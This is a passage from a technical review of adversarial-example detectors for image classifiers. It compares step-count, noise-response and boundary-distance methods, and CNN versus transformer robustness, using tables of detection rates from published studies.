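For BIM, (66 − 150)/60 = −1.40, which is below −1.28. Two counter-attacks vote "adversarial", so the ensemble flags the input, but it would accept it at k = 3. The definition of k matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because Zhao and colleagues' March 2021 preprint counts "benign" votes instead. There, k = 2 means that at least three of the four counter-attacks must vote "adversarial" for the input to be flagged.

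The rule can fail if the counts are far from normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten benign inputs cross the boundary after 40 steps and the other two reach the cap of 500. The mean is 132 and the standard deviation is 184, so the threshold is 132 − 1.28 × 184, or about −104. Counts can't be negative, so the detector would never flag any input.

Zhao and colleagues correct for this with a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the counts to a suitable power or takes their logarithms to make the distribution more nearly normal. With logarithms, the threshold in this example becomes 18 steps. Their real data seem to need such a correction. JSMA took an average of 240 queries on benign MNIST digits, and a threshold of 53 flagged about a tenth of the digits. A normal distribution with that mean and tenth percentile would put 5% of the counts below zero. An owner could also avoid the problem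 by using the tenth percentile of the observed benign counts as the threshold.

### AUROC by data set and primary attack

Zhao and colleagues compared their counts with earlier detectors on the networks that came with those detectors' code. The table gives the AUROC for each counter-attack. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows use Feinman and colleagues' networks, and the ImageNet rows use a ResNet-101. The last column gives the best earlier method tested on the same network:

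| Data set and primary attack | JSMA | BIM | BIM, L2 | DBA | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.965 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.950 | 0.916 |
| MNIST, BIM | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.979 |
| MNIST, JSMA | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.950 | 0.986 |
| MNIST, CW | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.654 | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.698 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 0.856 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.828 | 0.850 |
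| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.980 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.963 | 0.962 |
| ImageNet, JSMA | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 0.996 | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| ImageNet, CW | 0.987 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.964 |

On CIFAR-10, BIM's AUROC rises from 0.712 for FGSM examples to 0.998 for CW examples. The four attacks rank in the order expected from their CLEVER scores, with the step count better at detecting attacks whose examples are closer to the boundary. This is good evidence that the count follows distance, at least when averaged over a group of images.

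Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor FGSM result to the network, which classified only 80.3% of test images correctly. Many of its benign images were also easy to attack, and the AUROC was 0.899 on a more accurate CIFAR-10 network. But the attack probably contributed too. On the less accurate network, FGSM examples had a CLEVER score eight times that of BIM examples, so they were less suspicious regardless of how the benign images scored. The method that did best here, with an AUROC of 0.789, estimates how many dimensions the data around an input fill, so it doesn't depend directly on distance to the boundary.

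The choice of primary attacks favoured the step count in other rows. The BIM examples came from the version that stops at the first misclassification, and the CW examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used κ = 0, so both usually end close to the boundary. Apart from FGSM, these tests included hardly any examples deep inside the wrong class, although Zhao and colleagues' separate experiment with κ shows that an attacker can easily produce them.

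On MNIST, BIM as the counter-attack gave consistent results across three networks, with an AUROC of at least 0.987 against every primary attack. One of these attacks used gradients from a substitute network trained by the attacker, rather than from the protected network. The attacker ran FGSM on the substitute and transferred the resulting examples to the protected network. BIM's AUROC against these examples was 0.990.

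### What an ensemble adds

The next table shows how often the ensembles of four counter-attacks flagged each group of inputs. "NN" is the nearest-neighbour rule and "Z" is the Z-score rule. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks differ from those in the AUROC table.

| Inputs | MNIST, NN | MNIST, Z | CIFAR-10, NN | CIFAR-10, Z | ImageNet, NN | ImageNet, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.2% | 99.1% | 82.9% | 70.8% | 90.0% | 97.2% |
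| JSMA | 100% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| CW | 99.4% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 78.9% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| Substitute network | 99.4% | 98.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Benign | 1.9% | 5.2% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 10.8% | 11.8% |

The CW results on CIFAR-10 are surprisingly low for an attack that minimises distance. One possible reason is that Zhao and colleagues set CW's penalty constant c to 0.6 in this test, compared with 0.02 in the test that gave an AUROC of 0.998. The larger constant may have pushed the examples farther past the boundary. The two tests also used different networks, so we can't tell from them whether the constant was the cause.

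The ensemble helped most on CIFAR-10 with the nearest-neighbour rule, where accuracy averaged over the four attacks and the benign group rose from 87.9% with BIM alone to 92.7%. Elsewhere the gain was small or absent. On MNIST with the Z-score rule, BIM alone reached 98.6% and the ensemble 98.0%. On ImageNet with the nearest-neighbour rule, the L2 version of BIM alone reached 95.1% and the ensemble 94.5%.

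Voting reduces false alarms only if the counter-attacks wrongly flag different benign images. If four detectors each flagged 10% of benign images independently, at least two would flag the same image about 5% of the time. The measured rate was 5.2% on MNIST but 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 11.8% on ImageNet. Each counter-attack alone flagged between 10.4% and 12.0% of benign ImageNet photographs, so requiring a second vote removed almost none of the false alarms. This is probably because some benign photographs are close to the boundary, so every counter-attack can easily move them across it.

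Raising k, the number of votes required to flag an input, reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. On MNIST, requiring one vote caught 99.9% of adversarial examples but also flagged 25.2% of benign digits. Requiring three votes lowered these figures to 93.5% and 0.7%, and requiring all four lowered them to 72.9% and zero. Lowering the Z-score threshold has a similar effect. With k = 2, moving the threshold from −1.28 to −1.96 cut false alarms from 5.2% to 1.3% but lowered detection from 98.7% to 87.4%.

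Accuracy depended more on the choice of classifier than Zhao and colleagues suggest when they conclude that other standard classifiers perform similarly to nearest neighbours. In the published MNIST figures, nearest neighbours accepted 98.1% of benign digits and caught 99.6% of adversarial ones, while a support vector machine, which looks for a dividing surface between the two groups, accepted only 64.2% and caught 77.9%. In the preprint, which used a different MNIST network, the support vector machine came much closer, accepting 97.5% and catching 96.4%.

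### Queries, time and early stopping

The cost of detection is mostly the cost of attacking benign inputs, because they are the large majority in normal use and need the most steps. The table gives the average number of queries for adversarial and benign inputs, followed by the cut-off below which an input looks suspicious:

| Counter-attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 16 and 148, cut-off 122 | 14 and 65, cut-off 35 | 1 and 4, cut-off 2 |
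| BIM, L2 version | 38 and 352, cut-off 189 | 29 and 129, cut-off 71 | 1 and 7, cut-off 2 |
| JSMA | 20 and 240, cut-off 53 | 6 and 33, cut-off 13 | 6 and 67, cut-off 11 |
| DBA | 92 and 319, cut-off 195 | 252 and 744, cut-off 409 | 143 and 451, cut-off 219 |

A BIM step runs the network once forwards and once backwards, which took 16 milliseconds on CIFAR-10. At that rate, a benign image took about one second, while CLEVER took 1,150 seconds on another CIFAR-10 network. An earlier detector, which makes slightly altered copies of the network and counts how often the label changes, took about 30 seconds for a benign image (376 queries of 79 milliseconds each).

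The CIFAR-10 cut-offs allow many false alarms. Zhao and colleagues set them to match the earlier detector's 74.0% accuracy on benign images, so that the comparison would be fair. At this setting BIM detected 93.0% of adversarial examples but could flag up to 26% of benign images. If 10 of 10,000 inputs were attacks, there could be up to about 2,600 false alarms.

Stopping each run at the cut-off saves computation. On CIFAR-10, BIM would run for at most 35 steps, saving at least 46% of the average work on benign images. JSMA on MNIST would save at least 78%, since benign images take 240 steps on average and the cut-off is 53. Zhao and colleagues point out that the detection and false positive rates stay the same. The owner still needs full runs on a set of benign inputs to fit the mean and standard deviation, and can't later apply a higher cut-off to inputs that were stopped early without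 running them for longer.

An ensemble can save more time because its counter-attacks differ so much in speed. On a benign CIFAR-10 image, BIM, its L2 version and JSMA together take about four seconds. DBA takes about 32 seconds if each of its queries takes the 43 milliseconds that Zhao and colleagues measured per iteration. With k = 2, the detector could run DBA last, and only when exactly one of the other three has raised an alarm, because otherwise DBA's vote can't change the result. DBA remains useful for an owner who wants to keep the network's gradients private, because it needs only the network's predicted labels.

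### Counts of one and four

BIM takes little compute on ImageNet, but it measures distance very coarsely. At a cut-off of 2, the detector caught 95.2% of adversarial photographs and wrongly flagged 10.4% of benign ones. The flagged photographs must include counts of both 1 and 2, because if they all had the same count, the AUROC could be no higher than about 0.946, and the measured values are between 0.973 and 0.981. The detector therefore checks whether one or two steps are enough to change the class, which is close to running FGSM and checking whether it succeeds. A one-step attack has no useful step count, but its success or failure still gives some information about distance.

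Such small counts leave the owner little choice of threshold, because it can only move in whole steps. Flagging only a count of 1 would be stricter, and flagging counts up to 3 would be more lenient. With each attack, the two decision rules gave the same average accuracy on ImageNet, 94.08% for BIM and 95.08% for its L2 version, presumably because both rules split the counts at the only sensible place.

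BIM also had the lowest AUROC of the four counter-attacks against three of the four primary attacks on ImageNet, although it was the best or nearly the best on the smaller images. JSMA's average step counts of 6 and 67 leave much more room to rank photographs and adjust the threshold. A smaller step size should give BIM more room too. If the boundary is nearly flat over this distance, dividing the step size by ten would raise BIM's average benign count from 4 to at most 40. At 18 milliseconds per step, 40 steps take less than a second per photograph. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the attack parameters and expected that doing so could improve the results.

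## When adversarial inputs need more steps, not fewer

Zhao and colleagues' detectors flag an input when a counter-attack changes its class in unusually few steps. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, proposed the opposite rule, flagging an input when the counter-attack needs unusually many steps. Both groups reported good detection on ImageNet photographs. The two rules can both work because the groups measured distances to different boundaries, and because some attacks push an image much deeper into the wrong class than others do.

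### Close to a boundary but stable under noise

Yu and colleagues base their rule on two properties of natural images. Random noise rarely changes an image's class, but a decision boundary lies close by in some direction, and an attack can find it by following the gradient. They cite theoretical arguments that a nearby boundary is unavoidable when the input has enough dimensions.

An image can have both of these properties, even though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose a benign photograph of 150,528 numbers lies at an L2 distance of 0.3 from a flat boundary. A change of that size, spread evenly, moves each number by 0.0008, about a fifth of one brightness level. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per number has an L2 size of about 39, which is 130 times as large. But almost all of this noise runs parallel to the boundary. The part that points towards the boundary has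 a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it exceeds 0.3 and moves the image across the boundary about once in 740 tries.

By contrast, the noise carries an adversarial image 0.01 past the same boundary back to its original class 46% of the time. At 0.5 past the boundary, noise almost never does this, but a counter-attack has to move the image farther than it would have to move the benign photograph. Yu and colleagues hypothesised that most adversarial images have one of these two properties.

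The flat example also shows a weakness in the hypothesis, because an adversarial image exactly 0.3 past the boundary would match the benign photograph on both tests. Only experiments can determine how easily an attack reaches such a point in a real network.

### The noise criterion and the two step counts

The detector of Yu and colleagues takes three measurements of each input x:

- The noise response Δ is the total change in the class probabilities after adding Gaussian noise η. If h(x) is the list of probabilities, Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + η)‖₁, the sum of the absolute changes.
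- The targeted step count Kₜ is the number of PGD steps needed to reach a chosen class other than the predicted one.
- The untargeted step count Kᵤ is the number of PGD steps needed to reach any other class.

For example, suppose noise changes the probability of "cat" from 0.80 to 0.70, "dog" from 0.18 to 0.26, and "fox" from 0.02 to 0.04. Then Δ is 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.20. The largest possible value is 2, when all the probability moves from one class to another.

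Each of the three measurements has its own threshold, and the detector flags an input if any measurement exceeds its threshold. Each threshold therefore has to be stricter than it would be alone. Yu and colleagues reported results at overall false positive rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. If false alarms from the three measurements were independent, each measurement could flag only about 7% of benign images for an overall rate of 20%.

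The noise must be weak enough to leave predictions on benign images almost unchanged, so its standard deviation could be 0.1 on ImageNet but only 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The targeted attack used to count steps on ImageNet had a step size of 0.005, a box radius of 0.03 and a cap of 200 steps, which was enough for most benign images to cross the decision boundary.

The untargeted count used the same box, but with a step size of 0.2 and a cap of 1,000 steps. A sign step of 0.2 would take every pixel to the edge of the box in one step, so the attack presumably multiplies the gradient itself by 0.2. Its steps would then be very short when the network's output is saturated. A targeted attack doesn't have this problem, because the loss for an improbable class still has a large gradient. Yu and colleagues also said they used different settings because of saturated probabilities. Their untargeted count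 therefore reflects confidence as well as distance, unlike a BIM count.

### Detection rates on three networks

Yu and colleagues first tested their detector against attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. On ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 0.03 and a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of CW examples. Feature squeezing, the earlier detector of Xu and colleagues, caught 66.9% of PGD examples and 30.4% of CW examples. With changes of up to 0.1, which are often visible, Yu and colleagues' detector caught 89.6% of PGD examples but only 57.0% of CW examples.

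In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the noise criterion perfectly separated ordinary adversarial images from benign ones, but the two groups' targeted step counts were indistinguishable. The adversarial images' counts rose above the benign range only when the attacker also made the images resistant to noise, which pushed them deeper into the wrong class. The step criterion is therefore meant mainly to catch images made to evade the noise criterion.

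The next table covers attackers who knew about all three criteria and tried to satisfy them. It gives the lowest detection rate across six attack settings, with pixel changes of up to 0.1. The single-criterion columns and the first combined column use a false positive rate of 20%.

| Network and images | Noise only | Targeted steps only | Untargeted steps only | Combined | Combined, 10% false positives |
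|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 6.6% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.0% | 26.4% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 36.2% | 17.3% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 19.9% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 37.4% | 18.7% |

The combination does better than any single criterion because attacks that pass one tend to fail another. On ResNet-101, a PGD attack with a low learning rate failed the noise criterion 58.5% of the time and the targeted criterion 20.5% of the time. With a learning rate ten times as high, the rates were 6.6% and 72.4%. Still, a detection rate of 49% at a false positive rate of 20% is a modest gain, since flagging images at random would catch 20% of attacks.

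CIFAR-10 satisfies neither of the detector's assumptions well. The network tolerated little noise, and Yu and colleagues argue that its benign images lie farther from the boundary because they have fewer dimensions. They advise using the detector only where both assumptions hold. An independent re-evaluation in 2020 found that the defence failed.

### Which boundary the step count measures

The targeted criterion aims at a chosen class, so it largely ignores the boundary the primary attack has just crossed. Zhao and colleagues showed with CLEVER estimates that this removes much of the difference between benign and adversarial inputs.

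The running times that Yu and colleagues reported show how targeted and untargeted counts differ. Each step costs about the same, so a longer time means more steps. The table gives the average time per image in seconds:

| Images and criterion | Benign | PGD examples | CW examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, targeted steps | 0.403 | 1.057 | 3.46 |
| ImageNet, untargeted steps | 4.512 | 0.138 | 0.241 |
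| CIFAR-10, targeted steps | 0.379 | 0.128 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted steps | 5.230 | 0.055 | 9.631 |

On ImageNet, adversarial images needed more steps than benign ones when the counter-attack aimed at a chosen class. When it could stop at any class (an untargeted attack), benign images needed over 30 times as many steps as PGD examples. Zhao and colleagues' detectors rely on benign images needing more steps. On CIFAR-10, PGD examples needed fewer steps than benign images with both kinds of counter-attack. Flagging inputs with high untargeted step counts would miss almost all of these PGD examples, while flagging those with low counts might catch many of them.

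CW examples on CIFAR-10 took almost twice as many steps as benign images on the untargeted criterion. Yu and colleagues attribute this to their version of CW, which optimises the margin between logits and moved images much farther into the wrong class. The choice of target class therefore can't explain the whole disagreement.

### Where the primary attack stopped

The confidence parameter κ allows a direct test of depth. The MNIST counts from Zhao and colleagues' experiment with κ have already appeared as evidence that the step count follows the margin. The table adds the counts for 100 CIFAR-10 images and the average L2 size of the attacker's change:

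| κ | MNIST, steps | MNIST, L2 change | CIFAR-10, steps | CIFAR-10, L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.71 | 1.37 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 10.36 | 1.91 | 8.53 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 20.28 | 2.11 | 17.29 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 31.29 | 2.32 | 24.47 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 42.59 | 2.53 | 34.4 | 0.99 |

On MNIST, the count became 42 times as large while the attacker's change grew by only 48%. Most of the attacker's change is needed to reach the boundary, and each further logit of margin adds about 0.1 to its L2 size. On CIFAR-10, the count became 25 times as large and the change 2.4 times as large.

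Zhao and colleagues reported no step counts for benign images in this experiment. In their step measurements on other networks, BIM needed an average of 65 steps for benign CIFAR-10 images, and the detector flagged images that needed 35 or fewer. The average of 34.4 at κ = 8 is almost at that cut-off, so a detector with these settings might miss nearly half of such examples. If the average kept rising at the same rate, adversarial images would need more steps than benign ones, on average, once κ passed about 15.

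On MNIST, the step count for adversarial examples can rise further before they escape detection, because benign digits needed 148 steps and the cut-off was 122. Extending the line to κ = 20 gives about 105 steps, still below the cut-off. This agrees with a separate test in which Zhao and colleagues' Z-score detector missed only about 3% of MNIST adversarial examples at κ = 20.

For a fixed-budget attack, the linear case gives the point at which the order reverses. If the original image is at distance d from the boundary and the attack moves it straight across by a total of ε, the adversarial image lies ε − d past the boundary. It is farther from the boundary than the original whenever ε is more than 2d, as in the earlier linear example.

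Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured such a reversal. They attacked a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network using PGD with a budget of 8/255 per pixel, then used DeepFool and a binary search to estimate the L2 distance to the nearest boundary. The average was 0.27 for the original images and 0.37 for the adversarial ones. They also found that the straight line from each original image to its adversarial version crossed the boundary 43% of the way along, on average. This puts the adversarial image 1.33 times as far from the crossing as the original, close to the 1.37 ratio of the measured distances.

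A single attack setting can produce some adversarial examples that need more steps than the average benign input and others that need fewer. With a budget of 0.031 and a flat boundary, an image that starts 0.005 from the boundary ends 0.026 past it. One that starts at 0.016 ends 0.015 past it, so its distance barely changes, and one that starts at 0.028 ends only 0.003 past it. A detector could flag both very low and very high step counts, but it would still accept the examples in the middle. Such overlap probably contributed to the poor results Zhao and colleagues got when they used step counts to detect FGSM examples on CIFAR-10.

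### Distances in many directions

A single step count describes one path out of the predicted class. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) measured the distance to the boundary in many random directions. They moved from the input along each direction in small increments until the predicted class changed, then recorded the distance and the new class. They used 1,000 orthogonal directions for each CIFAR-10 image. For each MNIST image, they used 784 directions and searched both ways along each, which gave 1,568 measurements.

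Distances along random directions are usually much larger than the boundary distance that BIM estimates. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to a flat boundary. Among the random directions that do head towards the boundary, the median crossing is about 80 times as far away as the nearest point. Random directions therefore measure how much of the surrounding space belongs to the predicted class, while BIM searches for the nearest point on the boundary.

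The neighbouring classes provide a second feature, which He and colleagues call purity. The top-one purity is the share of directions that lead to the most common neighbouring class. If 900 of 1,000 directions lead to "cat", 60 to "fox" and 40 to "deer", the top-one purity is 0.90 and the top-two purity is 0.96.

CW examples with κ = 0 had high purity. In the sample images that He and colleagues plotted, a small change in nearly every direction led back to the original class. The wrong class therefore seems to form a narrow protrusion around such an example, as Morimoto and colleagues suggested for some of their images.

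He and colleagues also made adversarial examples that keep their wrong class under small random changes. The boundaries around these examples were farther away, though generally still closer than around benign images. On MNIST, no single threshold on the minimum or median distance separated them from benign digits. He and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the full sorted list of distances and the first three purity values. The table gives its error rates on normally trained classifiers:

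| Images and training examples | Benign images flagged | CW examples missed | Noise-resistant examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on CW | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| MNIST, trained on noise-resistant | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on CW | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on noise-resistant | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |

A detector trained only on adversarial examples close to the decision boundary missed most of those farther from it. A detector trained on the farther examples worked for both kinds but raised more false alarms on benign images. The CIFAR-10 figures are less certain because the test set had only 100 examples.

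FGSM examples were the hardest to distinguish from benign images. When He and colleagues trained and tested the detector on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, it flagged 20.0% of benign images and missed 32.9% of adversarial ones. In a small ImageNet experiment, those error rates were 39% and 41%, little better than guessing. The ImageNet FGSM examples were almost 60 times as far from their originals as the CW examples were, and the classes around them were more like those around benign images. On CW and noise-resistant examples, both of the ImageNet detector's error rates were at most 4%. Looking in many directions therefore helps detect examples at moderate depth, but it doesn't work against every attack.

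The measurements are expensive. On the slowest network, collecting 1,000 directions for a benign CIFAR-10 image took about 70 seconds.

### How noise shifts the logits

A detector can also add noise without continuing until the predicted class changes. The test by Roth and colleagues checks whether noise consistently shifts the network's output towards one particular class. Let y be the predicted class and z any other class. The test subtracts the logit of y from the logit of z, both for the original input and for noisy copies of it. The shift towards z is the average increase in this difference from the original to the noisy copies.

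Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the test standardises each shift:

score for z = (average shift towards z − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shift for that pair of classes on benign training images. The detector flags the input if the score for any class z exceeds the threshold for that pair. Roth and colleagues set the thresholds on separate benign and adversarial images, to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives below 1%.

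Suppose an attacker has altered a cat photograph so that the network gives logits of 5.0 for "dog" and 3.0 for "cat". Adding noise changes the average logits to 4.2 and 3.6, so the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit rises from −2.0 to −0.6, a shift of 1.4 towards "cat". If benign dog photographs shift towards "cat" by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the score is (1.4 − 0.2)/0.4 = 3.0. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector flags the image and gives "cat" as the likely original class, even though the average logit for "dog" is still higher on the noisy copies.

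Noise alone often fails to restore the correct label. When Roth and colleagues added noise to adversarial images, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of other classes, but on average it never became the highest. They describe the adversarial region as a cone surrounded by the original class. Noise moves the logits towards that class even when the image is too deep in the cone for the noise to move it out.

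The table gives the results against PGD with 20 iterations:

| Images and network | Benign images flagged | PGD examples detected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
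| ImageNet, VGG11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

On the seven-layer network, adversarial images were farther from the boundary than benign images. A rule that flags small distances would have tended to flag the benign images instead, yet the noise test caught 95.0% of the attacks. Noise response can therefore supply information that boundary distance lacks, making it useful alongside a step count. The noise test's detection rate also stayed almost constant as PGD iterations rose from 10 to 1,000.

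The advantage was smaller for CW. On the seven-layer network, the test caught 91.6% of CW examples and flagged 4.8% of benign images. Against attackers who took the noise into account, detection on the three CIFAR-10 networks fell to 71–81%, with false positive rates of 3–5%.

A noise test runs the network forward and needs no gradients. Roth and colleagues used 256 noisy copies for each type and strength of noise and took a majority vote. They cut the time by a factor of about ten, without losing much accuracy, by using fewer copies and only the best type and strength. Yu and colleagues timed a simpler noise test at 0.07 seconds on a benign ImageNet photograph, compared with 4.5 seconds for the untargeted step count.

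### Noise tests on medical scans

In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) later tested the noise response on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. For each type of image, they adapted three pre-trained networks to distinguish healthy from diseased cases. Their detector adds Gaussian noise eight times, takes the median change in the network's output and compares it with a threshold. The default threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes seen on benign images.

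On average, across nine combinations of network and image type and the four primary attacks, the detector caught 94.8% of adversarial images and flagged 3.0% of benign ones. Detection rates ranged from 81.7% for FGSM on retinal photographs to 99.8% for DeepFool on brain scans.

Several choices made this test easier than clinical use would be. Each primary attack stopped when the class changed, which leaves the image close to the boundary, where noise has the most effect. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska left out failed attacks and scans that the network had misclassified. They also chose the best noise strength for each network and image type, apparently on the same images they used for the results.

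Some of the other figures include failed attacks. On all 624 chest X-rays in the test set, one network's detector caught 86.1% of attacked images and flagged 3.0% of benign ones. Keeping only the 429 scans for which the original prediction was closest to the correct answer raised detection to 98.0% and lowered false alarms to 1.8%. A hospital could not apply this filter to new scans, because it requires knowing the correct diagnosis. It could reject scans with uncertain predictions instead, but that would not remove confident mistakes.

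Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that attackers would find it hard to make adversarial examples that withstand noise, but they did not test such an attack. Yu and colleagues tested one on ImageNet, and in the worst case their noise criterion alone missed most of the adversarial examples.

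## How the features change with architecture and training

Zhao and colleagues' cut-off for BIM was 122 steps on their MNIST network, 35 on their CIFAR-10 network and 2 on their ImageNet network. The images account for part of this difference, but two networks that classify the same images can give very different step counts.

### Margin divided by gradient

BIM's step count is roughly the input's margin divided by α times the L1 norm of the margin's gradient. A network can therefore raise its counts by having larger margins or smaller gradients. The table gives invented figures for three networks, with α = 0.001, for one benign photograph and one adversarial example:

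| Network | Gradient norm | Benign margin | Benign steps | Adversarial margin | Adversarial steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 6 | 60 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 400 | 6 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |

A threshold of 20 steps separates the two inputs on A and C but flags both on B. A threshold of 8 steps works on B but misses the adversarial example on A and C. The margin alone does no better, since a threshold of 3 logits works on A and B but misses the adversarial example on C, which is network A with every logit multiplied by ten. The step count corrects for that scaling because the margin and the gradient grow by the same factor, but it doesn't correct for B's boundary being closer to the photograph.

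Detectors that measure distance inside the network are also sensitive to how its weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every prediction unchanged but doubles distances at the layer between them. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), which applies the same ratio to hidden-layer activations, corrects for this by dividing the distances by the total variation, a measure of how widely the layer's values spread. A counter-attack on the pixels doesn't need this correction.

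Input resolution has a less simple effect. The earlier comparison between a digit and a colour photograph assumed the same average weight per pixel, which makes the gradient norm grow with the number of pixels. That assumption fails if a network first shrinks a photograph by averaging each block of four pixels, then classifies the result. Moving all four pixels in a block by 0.01 changes their average by 0.01, so the L∞ distance is the same as for the small photograph. The L2 distance doubles because four pixels have to move instead of one. A change of resolution can therefore require a new threshold for the L2 version of BIM even when the threshold for ordinary BIM still works.

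### Two networks for CIFAR-10

Zhao and colleagues ran the same counter-attacks, with the same settings, on two CIFAR-10 networks. One was a 12-layer convolutional network that classified 80.3% of test images correctly, and the other was a GoogLeNet that reached 90.5%. The table gives the AUROC for BIM and for the label-only attack, DBA:

| Primary attack | 12-layer network, BIM | GoogLeNet, BIM | 12-layer network, DBA | GoogLeNet, DBA |
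|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.712 | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.875 |
| JSMA | 0.955 | 0.989 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| CW | 0.998 | 0.918 | 0.983 | 0.900 |

FGSM examples are much easier to detect on GoogLeNet, while CW examples are harder. Both counter-attacks show the same pattern, so a quirk of BIM is unlikely to be the cause.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor FGSM result to the less accurate network, whose benign images were easy to attack. A geometric argument supports this. If the boundary is nearly flat, benign images that lie farther from it have higher iteration counts, and their FGSM examples end up less far past it because FGSM used ε = 0.05 on both networks.

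The CW result may be due to the larger penalty constant c in the CW attack on GoogLeNet. It can't be due to accuracy, since the more accurate network did worse. Zhao and colleagues' MNIST tests also suggest that c matters. They used two LeNet networks, with accuracies of 99.1% and 98.3%, and again raised c from 0.02 to 0.6. With JSMA as the counter-attack, the AUROC for CW examples fell from 1.000 to 0.946, while the AUROC for FGSM examples hardly changed (0.965 and 0.967). The two sets of tests also used different software, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the network.

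### Convolutional networks and transformers

Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters that apply the same weights at every position. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them using a mechanism called attention. MLP-Mixer also uses patches but replaces attention with simpler layers. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) attacked all three kinds of network on the same set of ImageNet-like photographs.

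The first two columns of figures below give the average L2 size of the changes that CW and DeepFool needed. The last two give the share of correctly classified images that PGD moved across the boundary with an L∞ change of at most 0.1 or 0.3 of one brightness level. Benz and colleagues' published success rates also count images that the network misclassified before the attack, but the table excludes them. "B" and "L" stand for base and large.

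| Network | CW | DeepFool | Within 0.1 | Within 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, extra pre-training | 0.468 | 0.425 | 15% | 60% |
| ViT-L, extra pre-training | 0.459 | 0.548 | 14% | 55% |
| ViT-B | 0.408 | 0.308 | 17% | 63% |
| ViT-L | 0.335 | 0.261 | 30% | 71% |
| Mixer-B | 0.375 | 0.339 | 18% | 58% |
| Mixer-L | 0.297 | 0.377 | 26% | 59% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.302 | 0.237 | 36% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.371 | 0.287 | 31% | 85% |
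| ResNet-18, extra pre-training | 0.295 | 0.132 | 42% | 93% |
| ResNet-50, extra pre-training | 0.380 | 0.149 | 37% | 90% |

Benz and colleagues concluded that transformers are generally more robust than convolutional networks. The transformers with extra pre-training have the largest distances. Without this pre-training, ViT-L has smaller L2 distances than ResNet-50, although fewer of its images lie within 0.3 brightness levels of the decision boundary. The choice of training data and norm can therefore change which of two architectures has the larger distances. Benz and colleagues also warned that publicly available models differ in many ways besides architecture.

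They noted one exception to their conclusion: transformers and Mixers can be less robust than convolutional networks against very small changes. At 0.1 of a brightness level, PGD's published success rate was 41.1% for Mixer-L and 35.8% for ResNet-50. But Mixer-L misclassified 20% of the images before the attack, compared with 7% for ResNet-50. Excluding those images, the success rate is 26% for Mixer-L and 31% for ResNet-50, so the exception disappears.

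The comparison also depends on which attack is used to measure distance. For the pre-trained ResNet-50, CW's average change to an image was more than twice DeepFool's. If both attacks succeed on every image, each average is an upper bound on the true average distance, so CW greatly overstated that distance. It did so much less for the pre-trained ViT-B. A label-only attack, which Zhao and colleagues would call a DBA, exaggerated the differences between models instead. On 100 images, its average change was 7.41 for the pre-trained ViT-L and 1.74 for ResNet-50, a ratio of more than four, compared with 1.2 for CW.

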